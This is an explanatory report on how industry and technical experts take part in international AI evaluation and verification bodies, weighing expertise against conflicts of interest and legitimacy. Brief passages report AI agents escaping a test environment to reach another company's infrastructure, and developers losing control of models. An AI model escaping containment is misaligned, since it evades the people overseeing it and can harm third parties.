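# How industry and technical experts take part in international bodies that verify and evaluate AI

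## The bodies, their tasks and why they need outsiders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, and in the past few years several governments have set up public institutes to test them. Some governments now want an international body that could test frontier models or check whether companies and states keep their promises about them. As of late November 2026, nobody has founded a general body with that power. Any such body will soon need outsiders, because companies, private testing organisations and individual scientists hold much of the knowledge the work requires, and the companies control most of the access to the models.

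At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that power, which once shifted among countries, is now moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons" (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). A body that oversees those companies will have to draw on their staff, their records, or people who have worked closely with them. Such outsiders are non-state participants: companies, trade associations, testing organisations, universities, civil-society groups and individual experts who do not represent a government.

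### Evaluation and verification

Evaluation means testing what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and a government institute wants to know whether the model can break into a company's network without human help. The testers build a mock network, give the model an attacker's tools, let it try many times, and record how often it gets in and how far it gets.

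Verification means checking whether a state or company has done what it claims or has agreed to do. Suppose several states agree that developers must register every training run above a certain amount of computing power, and a company declares that its latest run stayed below the limit. Inspectors would count the chips in the data centre, compare the electricity use and job logs with the declaration, and look for sites that the company left out. They could do this without prompting the model, while the testers with the mock network would not need to know where the developer trained it.

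Verification and evaluation overlap when the promise being checked is a promise to test. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board defines verification broadly enough to cover this case in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI*. CADE's summary of the brief, *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, gives the definition as the ability to attest independently to how developers train a system, what capabilities it has, and whether they have tested its safety properly. An inspector who has to judge somebody else's test needs an evaluator's skills as well as an auditor's.

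Between them, evaluation and verification call on four kinds of knowledge, and no single group holds them all.

Developers hold the knowledge of model internals, which covers the trained model, its training data, and versions without the usual safeguards. They can share or withhold this knowledge, though even they only partly understand their own systems. The Board's scientists consider current methods for reading a model's inner workings too immature to verify what it can do, so an inspector with complete access to the internals would still need to run tests.

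Compute records show how much computing power a developer used, where, and for what. Developers and the data-centre operators who rent out the machines have these records. Chip manufacturers know what they sold and to whom. According to CADE, the Board's scientists regard compute as one of the most promising places to begin verification, because it is physically traceable, it is harder to copy or conceal than code or data, and its hardware often comes from a small number of manufacturers.

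Private evaluators, government institutes, universities and developers' own safety teams all have some experience designing tests. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI system or a developer's practices and is neither the developer nor its customer. Results depend heavily on the tester's effort. A model that fails when prompted carelessly may succeed when prompted well, so a careless tester can mistake a flaw in the test for a weakness in the model. Testers must also contain the system they are testing. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Biometric Update recounts in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The developer's own staff ran that test, so inside knowledge does not guarantee a safe design.

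Domain expertise means knowing the field in which a model might do harm. A virologist can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work, and a network-security specialist can tell whether an attack on a mock network would succeed against a real one. Universities and companies employ such people, but governments hold some of the most sensitive knowledge, especially about weapons, and are reluctant to share it with an international staff.

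### The bodies that exist

The closest thing to an international evaluation body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. They established it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, they confirmed the new name and the United Kingdom became coordinator, as the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Department presented the name change as reflecting evolving priorities.

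The Network's members compare methods. After their San Diego meeting, the UK's AI Security Institute listed their points of agreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should decide the purpose of a test before designing it, and that reports should include estimates of uncertainty and let others repeat the work. They also agreed that evaluators should decide whether to measure the model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set the model up accordingly. Evaluators should also read transcripts for faults in the test and consider whether safeguards hold in other languages.

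The members did not settle how flexible a report template should be, how much to publish about a test that reveals a dangerous capability, or how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and software, rather than just the model. In July 2026 they met again in Seoul, with industry and civil-society groups present, and the Network completed its first guidance document, as the AI Security Institute reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

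These published accounts describe no right for the Network to enter a company, demand a model or rule on whether somebody has broken a commitment. Its members can agree on what makes a test sound, and an institution with inspectors could adopt their guidance. The members would still have to settle the questions about templates and disclosure before inspectors in different countries could be confident that their reports were comparable.

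The 40 experts on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began a three-year term on 12 February 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. The panel assesses evidence for all member states and does not inspect anyone. When it released its first thematic brief in September, Guterres invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it, as Asianet Newsable reported in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*.

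The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers over companies, though only within the Union's jurisdiction. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

### The call of September 2026 and its follow-up

On 21 September 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders who signed it want companies to be required to test models before deployment, and they want companies to give "qualified evaluators" enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member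 states to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first list had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, the list covered 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. In *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, and that the signatories had not created an agency, set thresholds or established a testing regime.

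Others took up parts of the idea within weeks. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body with a narrower job, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a report relayed from Reuters. The body would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The scientists also wanted developers to keep new frontier models off external networks at first, under independent oversight, and argued that voluntary industry commitments were not enough.

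The most substantial follow-up came in Paris on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories cite both the September call and the Network. France and the United Kingdom, absent in September, signed, as did Japan and Sierra Leone. The other five governments, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, already had a leader or minister on the September list. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or xAI. Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, so the list has evidently grown.

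The Paris signatories undertake to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. They are more tentative about incident reporting, where they see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They do not set up an institution. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

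The two texts differ on access. In September the leaders asked for mandatory testing and for evaluators with sufficient access. In Paris the developers agreed to support evaluation by independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which leaves a company much room to carry on as before. This difference is consistent with companies softening what they co-sign, but it cannot establish that they do, because the governments had changed too and in another passage all the signatories commit to complying with safety standards under national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation.

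At the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to an AFP story in The Express Tribune (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that states needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be in office when the deadline arrives.

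Divisions among UN members appeared almost immediately after his request. A UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in convening talks on non-military AI, a much milder step than inspection. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on AI for 15 December to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

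### Who would do the inspecting

These proposals cover what to check in more detail than who should check it. The Scientific Advisory Board's brief is the most technical of them. According to CADE, the board's scientists think inspectors could soon verify the amount and allocation of computing power, the origin of training data, the location of the machines and adherence to safety protocols. Inspectors would start by tracking compute and move gradually towards chips with built-in verification.

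Every method in the brief depends on particular people. An audit of compute use needs auditors who can read a data centre's logs and notice what is missing. Whistleblower protection helps only if employees know what their company has promised. Chips that attest to their own energy use or workload could spare a developer from revealing its model, but a manufacturer has to build them. The Board's scientists then want multilateral audits to make sure that nobody has hidden a vulnerability or a surveillance feature in the hardware. Those audits need chip security specialists who are independent of the manufacturer, and there may not be many.

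According to CADE's summary, the Board's scientists refer to "governments or international bodies" as the inspecting authority, and to coordination among governments, companies and standards bodies. If governments inspect, each needs its own experts and some right to look inside another country's companies, whereas an international inspectorate would hire or borrow its own experts. A standards body would more likely write the rules that private auditors follow. The brief does not represent the UN's official position.

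The September signatories' use of the verb "enable" also leaves open whether the institution would do the verification itself. Støre likened the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). This suggests it would have its own inspectors, but it could also enable verification by writing procedures and recognising laboratories while others carried out the inspections. The leaders also did not say who decides that an evaluator is "qualified". The Paris signatories place oversight with national authorities and add third-party evaluators. The 400 scientists' registry would need fewer inspectors, but it would depend heavily on companies to report their own accidents.

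Biometric Update describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce the rules and independent evaluators verify compliance. It adds that nobody has settled how to divide those responsibilities or who can enforce them. Those decisions will determine who appoints and pays the inspectors, what they may see, who reads their findings, and what a company can do if it thinks the findings are wrong.

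### Six ways to take part

International bodies in AI and in older fields have used, or could use, six main arrangements to bring in outsiders. In the table, accreditation means an authority's formal recognition that a laboratory or evaluator is competent, and where required independent, for a stated task. A secretariat is the permanent staff that carries out an international body's work. A secondment is a temporary posting in which a person works for one organisation while another employs or pays them. The table lists typical rights, which vary a good deal from body to body.

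| Form | Role | Usual rights | Typical participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Assesses evidence and advises | Drafts and agrees findings; cannot bind states | Scientist serving in a personal capacity |
| Observer status | Follows meetings and comments | Attends, usually speaks or submits papers; no vote | Trade association or civil-society group |
| Accredited evaluator | Carries out tests or analyses | Works on tasks within its accreditation | Independent laboratory or testing organisation |
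| Seconded staff | Does the secretariat's daily work | Internal access for a limited term | Engineer on loan from a company or national institute |
| Embedded evaluator | Tests and observes inside a developer | Access close to that of the developer's own staff | Employee of a third-party evaluator |
| Company membership | Takes part in the body's decisions | A seat, in some bodies with a vote | AI developer or data-centre operator |

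A person can hold more than one of these positions, either one after another or at the same time. For example, an engineer might leave an AI developer, join an accredited laboratory and later sit on an expert panel. Rules that cover only one of these positions would not apply to most of that engineer's career.

### Expertise, conflicts of interest and legitimacy

Three tests help to compare these arrangements. One is expertise, which requires both competence and access. A virologist who can use only the public version of a chatbot will learn little about what the model does once somebody removes its safeguards. A diplomat on a guided tour of a data centre has access but lacks technical competence. An arrangement passes the test only if the same person, or at least the same team, has both.

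A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or national tie that could bias judgement, or reasonably appear to. Owning shares in a developer is the clearest example. A testing organisation that hopes for another contract from the developer also has a conflict, as does an official whose government wants its own companies to win. Appearances matter because outsiders can seldom see whether a tie has changed a result. Capture occurs when such ties lead a whole organisation to serve the interests of those it is meant to oversee.

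Legitimacy is the belief of states, companies and the public that a body has the right to make its judgements, together with the grounds for that belief. Political scientists commonly divide it into input (who takes part), throughput (how fair the procedure is) and output (how good the results are). Guterres appealed to input when he told the Security Council that the Global Dialogue gives every country a voice. A company that wants to answer an inspector's finding before publication is asking for a fair procedure. Results are the hardest to show, since there is no record of the accidents a body prevents.

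The feature that helps an arrangement do well on one test can make it do worse on another. Take the mock-network test again, and suppose that an international body needs someone to judge whether the testers drew out the model's full ability. The best candidate helped to build the model, left the developer last year and still owns shares in it. She knows which settings weaken the model and which tools it handles well, and would spot within a day a flaw that a stranger might never find. If the body appoints her and she reports that the model is safe, a government with no AI companies of its own has reason to wonder whether her shares influenced her. If the body insists on a candidate with no ties, it may appoint someone who misses the flaw, and a procedure that looks fair will have produced the wrong result. The body could make her sell the shares, or let her advise while someone else signs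 the finding. Either step reduces the conflict, though she would still be judging the work of former colleagues.

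## Expert panels whose members serve in a personal capacity

An expert who serves on a panel in a personal capacity represents only herself. Her government may have nominated her and her employer may still pay her salary, but neither can tell her what to write, and neither has to accept what she signs. Governments like the arrangement because it gives them a scientist's judgement rather than another state's position. She may still have conflicts of interest arising from her salary, shares or former colleagues. Panels address these through procedures that run from nomination to the approval of the final text, and companies and governments can influence the result at several points in that process.

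The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is still working out these procedures. Its 40 members include employees of AI companies, and governments argued about its independence before it had any members. The Panel only assesses evidence, so it will not clear or condemn a particular product. A panel that reviewed inspectors' findings would face the same choices with much more at stake.

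### Nomination and selection

The UN filled its Panel by open competition. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied between late September and the end of October 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. After the review, he recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them.

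The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the Panel, sets the rules for this stage. The Secretary-General had to seek outstanding expertise and a balance of regions, sexes and disciplines. He also had to give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominated, but he did not have to choose them. He could pick no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees. Companies had no formal role, though the resolution did not stop their employees from applying.

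The officials who cut 2,600 names to 40 had most of the influence at this stage. The UN has published its criteria and the list of members, but its accounts do not cover how the reviewers weighed, for example, a company researcher's technical knowledge against her employer's interests. The Inquirer reported that the United States complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

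In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four of the panel's 40 members who work mainly for large American technology companies. The biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page are consistent with that count. Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Silvio Savarese is the chief scientist of Salesforce, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. Several other members have founded or run smaller AI businesses. None of the biographies mentions a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

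The limit of two members per nationality is a loose check on national influence. The UN lists only two members as Americans, but at least 11 of the 40 hold a post at an American university or company. For example, a Latvian and a Senegalese member teach at Princeton, and the Google DeepMind researcher is French. These ties need not make anyone favour American interests, but they make nationality a poor guide to whose goodwill a member's career depends on.

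In February 2026 the General Assembly voted on the whole list at once, with 117 in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate, who had asked for the recorded vote, called the Panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence.

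Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of one member, whom Russia had nominated. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies him as Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics. Ukraine's delegate told the Assembly that his close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, raised serious concerns about a conflict of interest. Neznamov's UN biography describes a narrower role at the bank, Sberbank, as managing director of "Human-Centric AI". He also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Either role at Sberbank is both a commercial and a political tie, because the state owns the bank.

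Ukraine objected to Neznamov, but it could only accept all 40 candidates, reject them all, or abstain. Voting on the whole list stops governments from blocking each other's scientists one by one, which would probably have turned the appointment into a series of bilateral disputes. The drawback is that nobody has to rule on a complaint about a particular candidate. In the UN's account of the meeting, no delegation raised the same objection to the employees of American companies.

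Oweke, who negotiated the resolution on behalf of 134 developing countries, recalls that his bloc wanted more say over nominations and a channel for governments to guide how the Panel was run. Richer countries opposed any such channel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a compromise, with a council of 40 member states alongside a separate committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four working groups. The council would have given governments an official place to press their views. Without one, they have to work through nominations, funding and persuasion.

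### Declaring interests and standing aside

A declaration of interests is a form on which an expert lists her jobs, consulting contracts, shares and research grants, and sometimes her spouse's job. Someone then has to review the form and decide how to handle any ties. A minor tie may only need to be disclosed. If a tie affects only part of the work, the usual remedy is recusal, which means the expert takes no part in drafting or voting on that subject. If it affects nearly all of the work, the appointing body can ask her to give up the tie, or it can choose someone else. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which governs studies by a network of science academies, justifies these precautions on the grounds that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent the panel is.

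Governments tightened the UN Panel's disclosure duty as they negotiated. An early draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". A later draft from the United Nations (2025) required disclosure on a continuing basis, but dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived". The final resolution follows the later draft. It required candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and it requires members to keep that information current. Without the word "perceived", a member who is sure of her own impartiality can more easily conclude that she has nothing to declare.

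The resolution contains no rule on who assesses the declarations, whether the UN publishes them, or when a member must stand aside. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles, so out of political expediency they adopted a vague text and left the Panel to write its own rules. The member states of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) decide its rules of procedure, including its conflict-of-interest policy, whereas the UN Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to draft its rules while also running its work.

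On 19 June 2026, the Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the EU's delegate asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest in practice when many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national institutes. The delegate also wanted assurance that those organisations could not follow the Panel's internal deliberations. Ressa replied that members disclose conflicts continuously, confidentiality arrangements are in place, support staff have limited roles, and the Panel strictly limits access to its meetings and documents. She added that members raise concerns about undue influence openly among themselves.

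Her answer covers leaks to employers quite well but hardly covers recusal. The Panel drafted in seven working groups, and members ranked and chose the groups they felt best placed to join. An employee of a large AI company could choose the group on economic implications, which has to describe how far a few companies dominate the market. The employee may know more about that market than anyone else in the group, but no published rule sets out whether he or she should draft the passage, comment on a colleague's draft, or leave the meeting. The group may well handle this sensibly, but readers of the finished report cannot tell whether it did.

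Other scientific bodies differ in how much they disclose about their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' declaration-of-interest forms, while the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports, according to *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

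Under the IPCC's method, people may be more candid about family finances because a committee reads their disclosure forms and the public does not. The committee is also responsible for acting on what it finds, though outsiders have to trust it to be diligent. Publishing the forms lets a rival scientist or a reporter notice an omission, but it does not oblige anyone to act on it. The two methods would work better together, with public forms and a committee that can order a recusal. The UN Panel requires disclosure, but it has neither public forms nor a publicly known committee.

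### Drafting, dissent and approval

The Panel had less than five months between its appointment and its first report. Each working group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept to the schedule and circulated drafts but had no extra say over the content. Members could read every group's drafts and attend every group's meetings. After an April meeting in Madrid, volunteers from all seven groups formed a smaller editorial team to make urgent decisions. Any other member could join its weekly meetings.

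These open meetings limit what one person can do, because an engineer who wanted to soften a finding about her employer would have to do it in front of colleagues from other institutions. They also favour members with the most time. Most members had two or three meetings a week on top of their ordinary jobs. An employer that lets a researcher spend half her week on the Panel gains influence even if it never instructs her, and a large company or well-funded national institute can afford this more easily than a small university.

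The Panel looked for agreement, but Bengio said that it sometimes had to limit itself to points with enough majority support. To stop a single member from blocking everything, it added a final sign-off in which each member reviewed the full text and either approved it or refused. The report would have recorded any refusal at the end, but nobody refused. Ressa described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who have to agree tend to move towards the centre.

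Cautious panel members, whether from companies or universities, can make a report more moderate. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) nonetheless includes some findings that are unfavourable to the industry. It warns that concentrated AI capabilities could undermine democratic accountability, and it finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. If any company members tried to keep these findings out, they did not succeed. People outside the Panel cannot compare the published text with earlier drafts, so they cannot tell whether the findings were originally stronger.

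Governments have no formal role in approving the UN Panel's text. The Panel had full discretion over the content, and the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line, which makes the conclusions hard for them to disown later but gives each of them a chance to weaken the wording. The UN Panel can also work much faster. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years, by which time a description of frontier AI would be useless.

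Governments still have indirect ways to press the Panel. It has to publish in time for an annual diplomatic meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At the June briefing, India's delegate asked for equal attention to AI's benefits for developing countries, and the EU's delegate proposed subjects for the Panel's shorter thematic briefs. Such requests are legitimate and public, and members can ignore them. Members may find it harder to ignore the General Assembly's review of the Panel's terms of reference, due in the session beginning in September 2027, by which time they will know which governments are likely to support renewal.

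The secretariat's formal role is to support the Panel with logistics and administration, and with substantive work when the Panel asks for it. The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give the job to the digital office and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies, because these bodies compete for mandates and money. In June, the United Kingdom's delegate asked how members and non-members had divided the drafting, and whether the Panel would publish its method. Ressa called the drafting collective, but neither co-chair explained what non-members had written, and neither promised to publish the method.

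### The criticism of July 2026

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not shown that it was independent. They said readers have to trust the members, when the Panel could have given readers a way to check. They did not accuse the Panel of capture.

The report contains no individual declarations of members' interests. It names the Panel's donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. However, it gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. The founding resolution encourages private companies and foundations to contribute, provided that the contributions are public. The Panel has arguably met the letter of that rule, but readers still cannot tell whether a donor paid for a single meeting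 or for most of the secretariat, which would create quite different pressures. Bengio asked governments for more money at the June briefing, so the Panel's dependence on its donors is real.

Tucker and colleagues also argued that the Panel relies heavily on results from AI developers or organisations close to them, although the Panel itself warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The critics' examples include benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly AI agents are becoming able to take on longer tasks.

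This seems to me the most important of their criticisms, because no rule about membership would fix it. The Panel's job is to synthesise existing research. If the companies have done most of the tests and chosen which results to publish, a panel of only independent academics would still be reading the same papers. The Panel calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic", so it cannot just switch to better sources. But it could state for each major finding who ran the test, who paid for it and whether anybody else has repeated it.

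The critics' claim that it is unclear whether governments filter the text is weaker, because the report and the UN's published answers both rule out outside approval. Their point about disagreement is partly right. They quote the report as admitting that "no member endorses every point", but it actually says that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", which is a much more ordinary disclaimer. Dissenters could go on record at the sign-off, but a member who doubted one finding in a long report would have had to refuse the whole text, and few people would do that after months of shared work. Readers can therefore tell that all 40 members found the report acceptable, but they learn almost nothing about which findings the members argued over.

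Tucker and colleagues propose that the Panel publish its method, meeting summaries and responses to feedback, and that it present competing views with a stated level of confidence. They want every member to declare their interests publicly, and they want a standing committee that can enforce recusal. They also ask governments to pay into a common fund, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular output, and to separate the scientific work from the UN's digital office, which has its own policies to promote.

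Meeting summaries, unlike public declarations, could conflict with the confidentiality that Ressa presented as a protection. A researcher may hesitate to criticise her employer's safety record if her words will appear in the minutes. The Panel could leave names out of the summaries, which would let readers follow the arguments without exposing the people who made them.

The June briefing does not answer this criticism because it came earlier. As of late November 2026, the Panel does not appear to have published a reply or a conflict-of-interest policy. The United Kingdom had asked for public operating procedures on the day of the appointment.

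### The European Union's panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel with stricter entry rules and more power. Its members cannot work for an AI provider as employees or contractors during their term, Agence Europe reported in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The European Commission's (2025) call for applications requires declarations of interests that also cover close family, and members must update them whenever something changes. The Commission publishes the declarations alongside the members' biographies.

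The European Commission announced the panel's first members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission's current list has 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission describes most of them as academics, with the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. No country can have more than three members. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and about AI systems that help to improve their successors.

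If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a qualified alert. An alert needs a simple majority and must include reasons and supporting facts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission can then investigate the model and ask the developer for changes. It can also classify the model as one with systemic risk, which requires the developer to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

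A third of the members, or 20 if all the seats are full, can authorise a request that the Commission obtain documents from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse. The Commission can also appoint panel members as outside experts to evaluate a model. The same scientist might then vote for an alert about a model and later test it, with their reputation at stake if the alert proves wrong. The Commission could avoid this by choosing evaluators who had not argued for the alert.

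The EU's rules block the most obvious way for companies to influence the panel but leave it open to government influence. The Commission selects the members, decides whether to act on an alert and can refuse a request for documents. Under the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the panel adopts its rules of procedure by majority vote, but only on a proposal from its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. The UN Panel has more freedom to write its own rules, and it has no authority that would give anyone as strong a reason to influence them.

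Experts can still have ties to industry despite the ban on employees. The ban applies only during the term, so a researcher could in principle leave a developer shortly before joining and return soon afterwards. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, an evaluator that has tested models for developers. A contract between an evaluator and a developer may not count as a contract with the individual expert. University researchers may depend on company grants or computing power. People can notice these ties through public declarations, and the AI Act requires the AI Office to manage the conflicts the declarations reveal.

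### Company employees on the Montreal Protocol's panel

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has relied on company employees for more than three decades. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel tells governments whether substitutes for those chemicals work and what they cost. Committees under the panel specialise in uses such as refrigeration, fire protection and fumigation. Employees of companies that make or use the chemicals, or sell the alternatives, sit on these bodies with officials and academics. They serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests, which the treaty's secretariat publishes.

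Industry experts contribute knowledge that is seldom published in journals. In the early years of the Montreal Protocol, electronics manufacturers used ozone-depleting solvents to clean circuit boards. A university chemist could judge whether another solvent would remove the residue, but a factory engineer knew whether it would do so on a production line without ruining the components. Some manufacturers found ways to skip the cleaning. After a few companies showed that a replacement worked, it was harder for others to claim that a phase-out was impossible. Many companies also wanted a solution, because the treaty would restrict their solvent supplies whatever they told the panel.

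Methyl bromide was much more contentious. Farmers used this gas to kill pests in the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to stop using it by 2005, except for critical uses with no technically and economically feasible alternative. Governments nominated the uses they wanted to exempt, a specialist committee assessed each one, and the treaty's member states made the final decision. The United States asked for by far the largest exemptions. European governments and environmental groups objected that alternatives already existed for much of that use. The member states held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 to deal with the dispute and revised the committee's working procedures later that year.

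The change in the committee's task made its members' ties more troubling. An expert who says that a new solvent works helps or hurts a whole industry, often including her own company's competitors. An expert who says that Californian strawberry growers cannot manage without methyl bromide decides, in effect, whether those growers may keep buying it. Granting the exemption benefits members with links to fumigation companies, and refusing it benefits members who sell alternatives. Disclosure makes these interests known but does not make the judgement less contestable. The exemptions did shrink over the following decade as alternatives spread, which suggests that the process could still reach restrictive decisions.

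### What excluding company employees costs

A common argument for seating company employees is that a panel without them will be independent but out of date. This could easily be true in AI. The UN Panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double roughly two to three times in the year after an engineer leaves a developer. Her knowledge of how the company trains and tests models will also go out of date, but more slowly than her knowledge of what its latest model can do.

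Appointing a current company employee may not give a panel the knowledge it lacks. She probably owes her employer confidentiality, and serving in a personal capacity does not free her to describe an unreleased model. She can usefully explain why a published benchmark is misleading or a proposed test is impractical, but a recent employee or a good third-party evaluator could often do the same. Her work also has to be relevant to what the panel needs to know. Someone who runs a company's healthcare research or charitable projects may know little about how colleagues assess a frontier model for cyberattack risks.

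The UN and EU panels differ in powers and purpose as well as membership, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of including company employees. The UN Panel has company employees, yet its critics still found it dependent on published evidence from developers. The EU panel has none, but it can ask the Commission to compel a developer to hand over documents. That legal route seems more likely than an employee's goodwill to produce information that a company would rather keep private. However, the members need to know enough to ask for the right document, and the AI Office has to agree.

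The ozone panel is the strongest evidence for seating employees. Its company members had practical knowledge that academics lacked, and they could discuss much of it because their employers wanted to publicize working substitutes. An AI developer has less reason to publicize that its model can help an attacker or that its safeguards fail under pressure. The methyl bromide dispute also suggests that seating employees helps most when a panel is looking for solutions to a shared technical problem, and that it helps less and carries more risk when the panel has to rule on a named company's product.

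A panel can also consult company staff without making them members. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments and international organisations nominated an advisory panel that gave only technical feedback (Bengio, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts led by Bengio had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026). The UK government, which commissioned the report, has published the advisory panel's working procedures (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*). Industry and civil-society groups also took part. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) lists the Australian ones, including the company Harmony Intelligence.

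Under this arrangement, a company engineer can point out that a passage is out of date, and someone with no stake in the company decides whether to change it. The writers need enough expertise to tell a genuine correction from an argument that merely serves the company, and they must not accept a comment just because its author has seen the model and they have not. Publishing the comments with the writers' replies would help. The UN Panel's critics have asked it to do this with the feedback it receives.

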